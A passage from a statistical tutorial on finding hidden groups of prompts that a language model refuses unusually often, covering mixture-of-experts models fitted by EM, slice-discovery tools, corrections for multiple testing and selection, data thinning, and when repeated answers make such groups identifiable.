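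Grün and Leisch (2008), in *FlexMix Version 2*, analysed a trial in which 22 hospitals tested beta-blockers after heart attacks. The unit they grouped was the hospital rather than the patient, so all of a hospital's patients belonged to the same hidden group, and they included the treatment as a covariate in the experts. The best-scoring of the models they compared had three groups of hospitals, with the same treatment effect in two groups and no effect in the third. An evaluator who ran every prompt under two system prompts could use the same model, with prompts in place of hospitals and the second system prompt in place of the drug.

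In the running example the unit is the prompt, x enters only the gate, and the number of groups is fixed at two.

### Membership by hand

If the evaluator knew the true rates, finding each prompt's membership probability would take a few lines of arithmetic. Take a prompt that mentions a weapon or drug (x = 1) and that the model refused twice in five attempts. The chance of exactly two refusals is

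high-refusal group: 10 × 0.60² × 0.40³ = 0.2304

low-refusal group: 10 × 0.02² × 0.98³ = 0.0038

The gate puts 30% of such prompts in the high-refusal group and 70% in the low-refusal group, so

P(high-refusal group) = (0.30 × 0.2304) / (0.30 × 0.2304 + 0.70 × 0.0038) = 0.96

For a prompt with x = 0, the gate's probabilities are 2.5% and 97.5%. The full set of results is:

| Refusals in five answers | x = 0 | x = 1 |
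|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 26% |
| 2 | 61% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 or 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. Each refusal multiplies the odds of belonging to the high-refusal group by 0.60/0.02 = 30, and each answer multiplies them by 0.40/0.98 = 0.41. A single refusal is strong evidence of membership, but at x = 0 the odds start at 1 to 39, and the four answers among the five responses reduce them further.

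### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

A real evaluator doesn't know the rates and needs the memberships to estimate them, but calculating the memberships requires the rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between calculating the memberships and estimating the rates.

The data below are the expected numbers of prompts in the running example, rounded so that they add up to 800 and 200.

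| Refusals in five answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with x = 0 | 705 | 73 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Prompts with x = 1 | 127 | 18 | 14 | 21 | 16 | 4 |

**Start values.** Suppose the evaluator guesses refusal rates of 5% and 50% for the two groups, and a 10% chance of belonging to the high-refusal group at every value of x.

In the **expectation step**, the evaluator calculates each prompt's membership probability, wᵢ, as if the guesses were true. The results are 0.4% for prompts with no refusals, 7.9% for one, 61.8% for two, 96.9% for three and almost 100% for four or five. These probabilities don't yet depend on x, because the starting gate doesn't.

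**Maximisation step for the experts.** Each prompt now counts towards both groups in proportion to its membership. If rᵢ is the number of refusals for prompt i, then

new rate in the high-refusal group = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ 5wᵢ

The memberships in the high-refusal group add up to 78.6 prompts, with 229.6 refusals in 392.8 answers, a rate of about 58.4%. The remaining 103.4 refusals in 4,607.2 answers give the low-refusal group a rate of 2.2%.

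In the maximisation step for the gate, the evaluator fits a logistic regression of membership on x. Each prompt enters the regression twice, once as a member of the high-refusal group with weight wᵢ and once as a member of the low-refusal group with weight 1 − wᵢ. As Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter note, this regression usually has no closed-form solution and needs a numerical method. With a single yes-or-no covariate, however, the fitted probability of belonging to the high-refusal group is the average wᵢ at each value of x. Here that is 27.6/800 = 3.5% for x = 0 and 50.9/200 = 25.5% for x = 1.

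The evaluator then returns to the expectation step with the new values, and stops when the likelihood (the probability of the data under the current values) hardly changes.

| | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Final | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, low-refusal group | 5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Refusal rate, high-refusal group | 50% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 60% |
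| Share in high-refusal group, x = 0 | 10% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 1 | 10% | 25.5% | 29.4% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 30% |

The fitted gate is −3.63 + 2.78x, compared with a true gate of −3.66 + 2.82x, and the fitted odds ratio is 16.1, compared with 16.7. The differences come from rounding the counts. A real sample would also contain chance variation, so the estimates would usually be further from the truth.

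Some versions of the algorithm assign each prompt entirely to its more probable group before updating the rates. These versions are simpler and often faster, but Grün and Leisch point out that they don't give maximum-likelihood estimates. On the same data, such a version can converge to a rate of 62.9% for the high-refusal group and an odds ratio of 13.4, because it assigns all 18 x = 1 prompts with one refusal to the low-refusal group.

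### Restarts

Each pass of the EM algorithm raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop before it reaches the highest value. In the simplest example, both groups start with the same refusal rate and the same share at each value of x. The answers then carry no information about group membership, so every prompt keeps its starting probability. Both rates move to the overall average of 6.66% and stay there. The log-likelihood there is about 315 lower than at the solution above, so comparing it with any good run would reveal the failure.

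Evaluators therefore run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Some of the examples in Grün and Leisch use 5 starts per model, and Stewart and colleagues used 20 for their analysis of HarmBench. Checking that several starts reach the same maximum is also worthwhile. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) describes doing this and adding random starts whenever the best likelihood did not recur.

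Two runs can also reach the same solution with the groups in the opposite order. Sorting the groups by refusal rate makes the runs comparable.

### Software

The R package flexmix can fit this model directly. The data need one row per prompt, with columns for the number of refusals, the number of answers and x:

```
initFlexmix(cbind(refused, answered) ~ 1, data = prompts, k = 2,
            model = FLXMRglm(family = "binomial"),
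            concomitant = FLXPmultinom(~ x),
            control = list(minprior = 0), nrep = 20)
```

The first formula describes the experts, and the 1 means they have no covariates. The "concomitant" formula is the gate, and "nrep" is the number of random starts. If the data instead have one row per response, the evaluator has to add "| prompt" to the first formula, or flexmix may put responses to the same prompt in different groups. The package manual, *Flexible Mixture Modeling* (Gruen and Leisch, 2025), has a similar example with binomial experts, three groups and a covariate in the gate.

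During fitting, flexmix deletes any group whose share falls below the "minprior" setting. This avoids numerical problems but can remove the group an evaluator is looking for. A minimum of 5% would keep the high-refusal group in the running example, which makes up 8% of prompts. But if the evaluator analysed only the 800 prompts without a weapon or drug, the group would make up 2.5% and be deleted. Analysts sometimes apply such a minimum deliberately. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a survey analysis, required every class to exceed 5% of the sample.

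*StepMix*, a Python package by Morin, Legault and colleagues, fits latent class models with covariates. One-step estimation fits the groups and the gate together, as above. Three-step estimation fits the groups, assigns each case to one, and then relates the groups to covariates, so it needs a correction for wrongly assigned cases. The package's PyPI page also lists support for missing values and bootstrapping.

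Programs written for questionnaires may treat the five attempts as five different questions. A standard two-class model for five yes-or-no questions has 11 parameters, since each class has its own probability for each question. Repeated answers to one prompt are interchangeable, so the model fitted above has only four parameters, including the effect of x. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter also list Latent GOLD, Mplus and a procedure in SAS, and note that no single program fits every mixture-of-experts model.

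### Reporting the result

The EM algorithm doesn't produce standard errors, so software calculates them afterwards from the curvature of the likelihood at the solution. In flexmix, the "refit" function does this. A report on the running example could include the following table, in which the intervals are approximate.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the high-refusal group | 8.1% | 6.3% to 9.8% |
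| Refusal rate, low-refusal group | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| Refusal rate, high-refusal group | 59.8% | 54% to 66% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 0 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 1 | 29.9% | 24% to 37% |
| Odds ratio for x | 16.1 | 9 to 29 |

The report should also give the model's implied refusal rate at each value of x, here 3.5% for x = 0 and 19.3% for x = 1. A model with the wrong groups could also match these rates, so the report should compare the predicted and observed number of prompts for each possible number of refusals.

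In this fit, 905 prompts have less than a 10% chance of belonging to the high-refusal group, 69 have more than a 90% chance, and 26 lie between. Of those 26, 18 mention a weapon or drug and were refused once, and the other 8 mention neither and were refused twice. Judging by the membership probabilities, about 10 of the 26 belong to the high-refusal group. A list of prompts to fix should show these 26 separately.

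The report should also print example prompts from each group, preferably drawn at random in proportion to their membership. Picking the most striking ones would make the groups look more coherent than they are. The examples are needed because the fit gives only numbers, and a refusal rate of 59.8% is equally compatible with a trigger word, an ambiguous topic or a quirk of the judge. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of a related problem in educational testing, points out that interpreting hidden classes requires information beyond the response patterns.

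Evaluators should also list the other models they tried. Grün and Leisch analysed the publications of biochemistry PhD students and reached different models depending on the order of their modelling choices. In one model, gender affected the number of articles within each group, and in another it affected which group a student belonged to. They also warn that the p-values from "refit" are too optimistic if the analyst used the same data to choose the model.

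Sometimes the fit finds nothing useful, and that is the correct result to report. Mattie and Levman (2026), in *Psychosocial distress is a stronger correlate of psychiatric symptom burden than cannabis*, used flexmix on data from about 1,000 young adults to look for a subgroup especially vulnerable to cannabis. They found no robust and interpretable subgroup. This is evidence against the idea that a distinct vulnerable group drives the average effect, but it doesn't rule out a small vulnerable group.

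### Data on which to try it

Larsen's experiment, which tested Llama 3.1 8B and three other models, is close to the design the method needs. The prompts are harmful, so the group to look for is the prompts that a model often answers. The three labels (refuse, partial and comply) would require experts with three outcomes instead of two.

Larsen collected five answers per prompt at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the label changed between attempts for only 5.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's prompts, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1.0. The five answers at temperature 0 are therefore close to copies of one answer, but the binomial expert would treat them as independent evidence. With the rates in the running example, it would multiply the odds by 30⁵, or about 24 million, when a factor near 30 would be more appropriate. Using only the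 answers at temperature 1.0 avoids most of this problem and still leaves five per prompt.

Larsen's own analysis uses logistic regression on features such as word length and sensitive terms to predict which prompts are unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. Given one unstable and one stable prompt, the regression rates the unstable one as more likely to be unstable 73% of the time. But the analysis counts prompts as stable whether the AI model always answers them or always refuses them. These are opposite outcomes for safety, and a mixture model could put them in different groups.

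Whether a prompt requests copyrighted text would be an obvious covariate for the gate. Larsen classified 89.3% of 112 such prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts. The compliance rate for copyright requests was 45.9%. The category figures are only a rough guide, because copyright, hacking and misinformation together would contain about 130 unstable prompts, more than the total of about 125 that Larsen reports for Llama.

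An evaluator could also use Stanford's public table of *XSTest* responses, which has one label for each of 81 models on each of 450 prompts. One approach is to group the prompts and treat the models as the repeated attempts. The groups would then consist of prompts that many models handle badly, and the experts would need a term for each model's general tendency to refuse. Grouping the models instead would show whether developers have produced a few distinct styles of refusal.

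## The case for searching directly for badly served groups

A developer who mainly wants to know which prompts to fix may not need to model how all the other prompts divide into groups. The developer can instead search the covariates, or the text of the prompts, for describable sets of prompts on which the language model fails unusually often. Computer scientists call such a set a slice.

### Growing a tree

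The simplest search tool is the regression tree. It divides the prompts in two by the covariate that best separates high refusal rates from low ones, then divides each part in the same way. For a split into parts with n₁ and n₂ prompts, the usual score is

gain = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (rate₁ − rate₂)²

The gain is how much the split reduces the squared differences between each prompt's observed refusal rate and the average of its part.

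Suppose that the evaluator in the running example records a second covariate, z, which marks prompts containing a violent verb such as "kill". It equals 1 for 25 prompts. None of them mentions a weapon or drug, and 18 of them belong to the high-refusal group. Splitting all 1,000 prompts by x gives a gain of 4.1, and splitting them by z gives 3.5, so the tree splits by x first. Among the 800 prompts with x = 0, splitting by z then gives a gain of 4.2. The result is three final groups, or leaves:

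| Leaf | Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon or drug | 200 | 19.4% |
| Violent verb, no weapon or drug | 25 | 43.8% |
| Neither | 775 | 2.1% |

The algorithm stops when the leaves or the gains become too small. But some split always has the highest gain, even in pure noise, and the basic algorithm doesn't test whether that gain could be due to chance.

### Testing before each split

Model-based recursive partitioning adds such a test. The analyst fits one model to all the data, checks whether its parameters stay constant as each covariate changes, and splits the data only where they don't. Psychometricians use the method to find groups of test-takers for whom a question is unusually hard. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts it to the errors of machine learning models.

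Applied to refusals, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Sort the prompts by one covariate, such as length.
2. Go through them in order, adding up each prompt's refusal rate minus the overall average. If length is irrelevant, the running total stays near zero. If long prompts draw more refusals, it falls steadily and then climbs back.
3. Divide the total's largest distance from zero by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the prompts' rates. A result above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.
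4. Repeat this for every covariate, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Split by the most significant covariate, at the point where the total was furthest from zero.
5. Start again within each part, and stop when no covariate passes or the part is too small.

In the running example, x gives a value of about 4.5, far above the threshold. The refusal rates with and without the violent verbs are 43.8% and 5.7%, but the verbs give a value of only 1.6 among all 1,000 prompts because 25 prompts can't move the running total very far. After the split on x, the verbs' value among the remaining 800 prompts rises to 3.1.

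Debelak's simulations show the same weakness with small groups. In samples of 500 with a fixed difference in error, the test detected a group of 100 in 91% of cases and a group of 50 in 32%. False alarms stayed at or below 5%. The search tool SliceLine raised false alarms in 94% of samples of 100 when Debelak tuned it for sensitivity, and it detected nothing at its default setting. The comparison is a little unfair because SliceLine ranks slices and leaves the testing to the user.

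### Slices without recorded covariates

Trees need covariates that someone has recorded. Early slice-finding tools had the same limitation, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes, and later ones learn the groups from the data. An influential example is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which has three steps:

- **Embed.** A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that inputs with similar content are close together.
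- **Slice.** A clustering model looks for regions of this space where the classifier makes similar errors.
- **Describe.** The software compares each region with the embeddings of candidate phrases and picks the phrases that match best.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known, coherent slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed most of them. It named the slice exactly in 35% of settings.

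Domino's clustering step fits a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions together. Slice discovery therefore overlaps with modelling hidden groups. The main difference is that slice discovery keeps only the groups with high error rates and tries to name them.

### Tools for language models

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of topics from the questions in a benchmark. It uses a language model to describe the skill each question requires, embeds and repeatedly clusters these descriptions, and uses the language model again to name each cluster. It then tests whether accuracy in each cluster is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a cluster as a weakness only if all of its sufficiently large subclusters are also significantly below the threshold, so a problem with one kind of algebra isn't reported as a weakness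 in algebra generally. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting arrangements and 49.1% on geometry that uses trigonometry.

EvalTree's most relevant result for refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In a cluster about communication in sensitive contexts, small models such as Zephyr-7B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The pattern was real, but the fault lay in the scoring, so an evaluator should read examples from a cluster before concluding that the model is at fault.

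In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) directly searched a safety dataset of about 38,000 prompts, with safety labels for pairs of responses. As features, they recorded which of 5,000 clusters of related words appeared in each prompt. Divisi samples some prompts, scores every one-feature rule that fits them, and extends the best rules one feature at a time. When a prompt contained words from both a law-enforcement cluster and a law cluster, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The rate was 80% for the law-enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so the law-enforcement cluster accounts for most of the pattern.

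Another search was for prompts with one safe and one unsafe response. These made up 15.9% of all prompts, 29% of those requesting addresses, and over 38% of those that requested addresses and contained "try" or "trying". The last group was small, and probably no one would have named it in advance.

A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an annotator confirm whether selected errors in toxicity classification belonged to the same slice. On several slices, their method reached competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available labels for slice membership.

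### A rule or a gate

A rule is easier to act on than a gate. Anyone can apply "violent verb, no weapon or drug" to a new prompt, and a developer can write more prompts that fit the description and train the model on them. Some clustering methods don't even provide a way to assign new prompts to a group. Acharya and Yener (2026) explain in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* that ordinary hierarchical clustering only divides up the sample at hand, whereas k-means can also assign new cases.

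But a rule puts every prompt either inside or outside a group, whereas a gate gives each prompt a probability of belonging to each group. In the running example, the weapon-or-drug leaf still mixes the two hidden groups. The tree's two splits remove about 26% of the squared variation in the observed rates, while dividing the prompts into the true hidden groups would remove 77%.

The choice between a tree and a mixture of experts depends on how much the recorded features can explain. If a trigger word accounts for most refusals, a tree will find it and the mixture's gate adds little. If refusals depend on something nobody has recorded, a tree can only give averages over groups that mix affected and unaffected cases.

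### A search always finds something

The main objection to all these tools is that some group will always look worst. If the groups don't truly differ and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for 20 groups and 99.4% for 100. Automated searches usually examine far more than 100 groups. Sivaraman and colleagues calculate that 100 yes-or-no features give over 1.3 million possible rules with up to three conditions each. A mixture model can also produce spurious groups.

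The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 100 tests, so each group would have to pass at 0.05%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the average share of false findings among those reported. With 100 groups and a limit of 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.1%, the second smallest with 0.2%, and so on, then accepts every group up to the last one that passes. EvalTree makes no such correction, but Zeng and colleagues checked the weak clusters on separate questions, and accuracy there was generally below the threshold, as intended.

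*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) instead uses decoys, which its procedure, JANUS, creates by randomly shuffling each property's yes-or-no labels across the questions. The decoys show how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. If the difference exceeds some threshold for 5 of 41 real properties and 1 of 100 decoys, the expected number of chance findings is 41 × 1/100 = 0.41, or about 8% of the five. JANUS accepts a threshold if this percentage is at most 10%. It then rechecks the selected properties on separate questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

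Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered 59 of 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. Among the 115 questions, SliceLine found a group with a 93% error rate, but JANUS confirmed none of 41 candidate properties. JANUS tested different candidates, so its result doesn't refute SliceLine's group, which combines three properties. A related analysis of the same benchmark gives clearer reason for caution. Questions with a high density of entity phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but the gap was 5 points on the separate questions.

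Repantis and colleagues also report weaknesses in JANUS. When they shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same recheck. Benjamini–Hochberg with the recheck therefore seems the better default. JANUS also rarely detected moderate differences. In simulations with the sample sizes of their three audits, it confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and a difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. A search of about 100 prompts that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model treats all groups alike.

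### Testing a group on the data that defined it

Even a single test is misleading if the evaluator used the same data to define the group. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 prompts, with five answers per prompt, and every prompt has the same 6.64% chance of refusal. The group with the most refusals will typically have an observed rate of about 11%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from roughly 7.5% to 15%, which excludes the true rate. That group's high rate is due to chance, and the interval doesn't correct for the evaluator choosing the group because of it.

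Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured the effect for regression trees in *Inference conditional on selection*. When no real differences existed, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for a leaf's average contained the true value only 36% of the time. With strong differences, they contained it 91% of the time, because the search then finds the right leaf almost every time. In refusal data, the estimate for a group refused 60% of the time probably needs little protection from this error, while the estimate for a group refused 11% of the time needs a lot.

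People can introduce the same bias without software. If the evaluator thought of violent verbs while reading refused prompts, those refusals helped define z, and the 43.8% rate is suspect. Repantis and colleagues therefore require that a property be tested on data that excludes any errors used to propose it.

Bi and colleagues review four remedies, each of which has a cost.

Sample splitting uses some prompts to find the groups and the rest to estimate their rates. It works with any search, including an informal one. "Honest" trees use it, though an evaluator who tests many leaves still has to correct for the number of tests. The main drawback is that one part may contain very few prompts from a rare group. With an even split, each half would have only about 10 of the 20 high-refusal prompts without a weapon or drug. Acharya and Yener used sample splitting to compare ways of choosing whom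 to target with health interventions. The best-scoring method varied between experiments, and no difference between methods was statistically significant on the held-out people after correction.

Selective inference uses all the data for both steps and calculates how the search changes the distribution of the result. This allows the best possible search, but the analyst must specify the procedure exactly, so the search can't consist of a person browsing through refusals. The intervals can also be extremely wide when the chosen group scored only slightly better than another. A newer version adds random noise to the search and usually gives narrower intervals. The methods for trees assume that outcomes are normally distributed with a known variance, which poorly describes refusal rates that are mostly zero.

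Synthetic nulls are simulated datasets without real groups. The analyst runs the entire search on each one and checks whether the result from the real data stands out. The simulation must otherwise be realistic, including in how much refusal rates vary between prompts. If it gave every prompt in the running example the same refusal rate, the average for a random group of 50 prompts would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of the true 2.5. Groups found in the real data would then stand out too often. Shuffling the covariates across prompts, while keeping each prompt's answers together, avoids this error.

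Data thinning, the fourth remedy, divides each observation into independent parts, and it suits repeated answers especially well.

### Half the answers, then new prompts

Suppose that a prompt has refusal probability p and the evaluator collects n independent answers. If the evaluator sets aside m of them at random, then

refusals in the first part ~ Binomial(m, p)

refusals in the second part ~ Binomial(n − m, p)

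and the two counts are independent. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) uses this result to split totals when the individual answers are unavailable. An evaluator who has the answers can simply divide them. A single yes or no cannot be split in this way, although *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) points out that one can sometimes combine single outcomes with identical covariates into a count and split that.

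Suppose the evaluator in the running example collects six answers per prompt instead of five. The evaluator uses three for discovery, flagging every prompt with at least two refusals among them, and the other three for estimation. The table compares the true hidden groups with a case in which every prompt has the same refusal rate.

| | True hidden groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 53 | 13 |
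| Their refusal rate, discovery answers | 78% | 67% |
| Their refusal rate, estimation answers | 59% | 6.6% |

The problem looks severe in both cases in the discovery answers, but the two cases differ clearly in the estimation answers. The method requires independent answers, so it would not work on Larsen's answers at temperature 0.

*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) warns that, with other kinds of data, thinning inflates false positives after clustering if the analyst assumes a single distribution for data that come from several groups. Dividing recorded answers avoids this problem because each prompt can have its own refusal rate.

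But the estimation answers come from the same prompts, so they can't show whether a description applies to other prompts. Suppose each of the 1,000 prompts also has one of 100 topic labels, with ten prompts per label, and the labels are unrelated to refusals. By chance, about four labels will have three or more high-refusal prompts. A label with exactly three has a refusal rate of 19.4%, and the estimation answers will confirm it, because the model does refuse those three prompts often. But the model would refuse new prompts with that label only 6.64% of the time on average.

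The evaluator can check the violent-verb rule only with new prompts. They could collect 50 benign prompts with violent verbs and five answers to each. If the true rate is 43.8%, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, easily small enough to distinguish that rate from the overall rate.

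## Whether evaluation data can identify hidden groups

New prompts make estimates more precise, but some questions about hidden groups cannot be answered with any number of prompts. A statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its parameters, except for the order of the groups.

The order of the groups is ambiguous, but this is harmless, and sorting them by refusal rate removes the ambiguity. The gate has a similar ambiguity, because adding the same line to every group's line leaves all the membership probabilities unchanged, so one group must serve as the baseline.

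Evaluation data cannot identify the hidden groups if two sets of parameters describe different groups but give every possible result the same probability. A larger sample or a different fitting method does not help. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter call this generic non-identifiability and warn that mixtures for discrete data, such as counts of refusals, often have this problem.

### One answer per prompt

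Suppose that the evaluator in the running example had collected only one answer per prompt. Even with unlimited prompts, the data would give just two numbers, the refusal rates of 3.45% without a weapon or drug and 19.4% with one. The model has four unknowns: the two groups' refusal rates, π₁ and π₂, and the share of prompts in the high-refusal group at each value of x. For any π₁ up to 3.45% and any π₂ from 19.4% upwards, these shares reproduce both numbers exactly:

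share at x = (refusal rate at x − π₁) / (π₂ − π₁)

The table shows three of the possible solutions.

| | Same as named groups | True hidden groups | Always or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, low-refusal group | 3.45% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, high-refusal group | 19.4% | 60% | 100% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 0 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.45% |
| Share in high-refusal group, x = 1 | 100% | 30% | 19.4% |
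| Chance of a second refusal after a first, x = 0 | 3.45% | 27% | 100% |

The solutions have very different implications for whether a user should retry a harmless request that has just been refused. The gate's true odds ratio is 16.7, but any value from 6.7 upwards would fit the data.

The same problem exists without a covariate. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives the simplest case, with two groups of equal size. Raising one group's rate and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the distribution of single answers unchanged. For example, rates of 10% and 30% produce the same distribution as rates of 0% and 40%.

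### Counting equations

Repeated answers supply more equations. If each prompt has N answers, the number of refusals can be anything from 0 to N. The frequencies of these N + 1 results add up to 1, so the data supply N independent numbers. A mixture of G groups has G refusal rates and G − 1 free shares, or 2G − 1 parameters. The data must supply at least as many numbers as there are parameters:

2G − 1 ≤ N

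Teicher proved in 1961 that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Identifying two groups takes at least three answers per prompt, identifying three takes five, and identifying four takes seven. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the condition to repeated labels from a language model. Separating two true categories takes at least three labels per item, if the labels are independent given the true category.

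With two answers per prompt and no covariate, the running example has many exact solutions. The three below all predict the same numbers of prompts with zero, one and two refusals.

| Rate, low-refusal group | Rate, high-refusal group | Share in high-refusal group | Prompts per 1,000 with three refusals in three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.9% | 15.1% | 13 |
| 2% | 60% | 8% | 17 |
| 4.0% | 100% | 2.8% | 28 |

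Identifying two groups takes at least three answers. The third separates the solutions in principle, as the last column shows. But with 1,000 prompts, the expected count of 17 has a standard deviation of about four, so an evaluator could easily mistake the true solution for the one in the first row.

Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter show the difference in a simulation with two groups, whose true rates are 26.9% and 81.8%. They fitted the same Bayesian model to two datasets of 500 trials each, one with 250 units and two trials per unit, the other with 100 units and five trials per unit. The estimates gathered around the true values with five trials per unit, but with two they spread along a curve of values that fit equally well. Adding more units would not have reduced that curve to a single point.

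Maximum-likelihood software can hide this problem because it reports only one of the estimates that fit the data equally well. Running the EM algorithm from several starting points can reveal it. If several runs reach the same likelihood with different refusal rates, the data do not identify the groups.

### Two groups or a continuum

Teicher's condition assumes that the evaluator knows the largest possible number of groups. Suppose there are no groups, and refusal rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With three answers per prompt, equal shares of the prompts would draw zero, one, two and three refusals. Two equal groups with refusal rates of about 21% and 79% would produce the same result. More generally, with five answers per prompt, three groups can exactly reproduce the results of any distribution of refusal rates. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) also notes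 that identifiability may fail when the rates are not limited to a few values.

If the groups are real, one more answer rules out solutions with more groups. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) proves that 2G − 1 answers make a solution with G groups unique among models with at most G groups, and that 2G answers make it unique among all finite mixtures. For two groups, these numbers are three and four.

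The reason is easy to see for refusals, and it excludes continuous distributions too. Let p be a prompt's refusal rate, and consider the average over all prompts of

(p − π₁)² (p − π₂)²

Expanding this gives powers of p up to p⁴. Four answers per prompt are enough to find the average of each power. For example, the average of p⁴ is the share of prompts that are refused all four times. The average of the expression is zero if every prompt has a rate of π₁ or π₂, and positive otherwise. In the evenly spread example, 20% of prompts would be refused exactly twice in four answers, compared with 16.7% under the two groups.

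More detailed labels can also reduce the number of answers needed. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three answers are enough for any number of groups if no group's label probabilities are a linear combination of the others'. At most two groups can meet this condition with yes-or-no labels, but three can with Larsen's three labels (refuse, partial and comply). Three groups may therefore need only three answers instead of five.

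An evaluator who also has to estimate the number of groups should collect more answers. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models* (2020) gives 3G − 1 ≤ N as a sufficient condition for the stronger form of identifiability that its method requires. Five answers satisfy this condition for two groups, as in the running example, and eight satisfy it for three.

### What the gate adds

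A covariate in the gate supplies further equations, because the same two refusal rates have to explain the data at every value of x. Let η(x) be the share in the high-refusal group, m(x) the refusal rate, and q(x) the probability that the language model refuses both of two attempts. Then

m(x) = π₁ + η(x)(π₂ − π₁)

q(x) = π₁² + η(x)(π₂² − π₁²)

Solving the first equation for η(x) and substituting the result into the second gives

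q(x) = (π₁ + π₂) m(x) − π₁π₂

The graph of q(x) against m(x) is a straight line whose slope is the sum of the two groups' refusal rates and whose intercept is minus their product. Two values of x with different values of m(x) determine the line. In the running example, q is 0.939% where m is 3.45%, and 10.828% where m is 19.4%, so the slope is 0.62 and the intercept is −0.012. The two rates therefore sum to 0.62 and have a product of 0.012, which gives the true rates of 0.60 and 0.02.

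So with a useful covariate, identifying two groups requires two answers instead of three. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter show that a gate-only model is identifiable if the same mixture without covariates is identifiable and the data determine the gate's coefficients. The straight line shows that a gate-only model can be identifiable even when the mixture without covariates is not.

The resulting estimates are less precise, though. With two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of 60% would run from roughly 45% to 75%. Two answers to each of 2,500 prompts would narrow it to about 50% to 70%. The same number of responses, collected as five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, gave an interval of 54% to 66%.

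The calculation also assumes that x has no effect within the groups. In the invented experts-only model, x changes the refusal rates, but 8% of prompts belong to the high-refusal group at both values of x. The straight line then gives rates of 2.9% and 46%, with shares of 1.3% and 39%. These are all possible values, so the evaluator could not tell from the result that they are wrong. If the covariate had three or more values, the evaluator could at least check whether the points lie on one line.

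### When a feature acts within the groups

Suppose the experts include a yes-or-no covariate x. With enough answers, the evaluator can find two groups among the prompts with x = 0 and two among those with x = 1, but may not be able to tell from the data which group at x = 0 corresponds to which group at x = 1.

Suppose two groups are equally large at both values of a binary feature x. The refusal rates are 10% and 40% when x = 0, and 20% and 70% when x = 1. The feature might raise refusals in both groups, from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 70%, or it might raise them from 10% to 70% in one group and lower them from 40% to 20% in the other. Both accounts fit these rates perfectly, but a developer would respond to them differently.

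Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter simulated a case of this kind with continuous outcomes. The true effects of a yes-or-no covariate were +2 in one group and −2 in the other, but effects of −3 and +3 fitted the data just as well, so the Bayesian estimates clustered around both solutions.

If the groups differ in size and x does not change their sizes, the sizes can be used to match the groups at x = 0 with those at x = 1. In the invented experts-only model, the 8% group at x = 0 must be the 8% group at x = 1. In the full regression, x also enters the gate, so the sizes can change and are no longer a reliable way to match the groups. The running example then has a second solution that fits exactly as well, in which a mention of a weapon or drug raises the refusal rate from 2% to 60% in one group and lowers it from 60% to 2% in the other. This solution is implausible, but no number of answers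 per prompt could rule it out.

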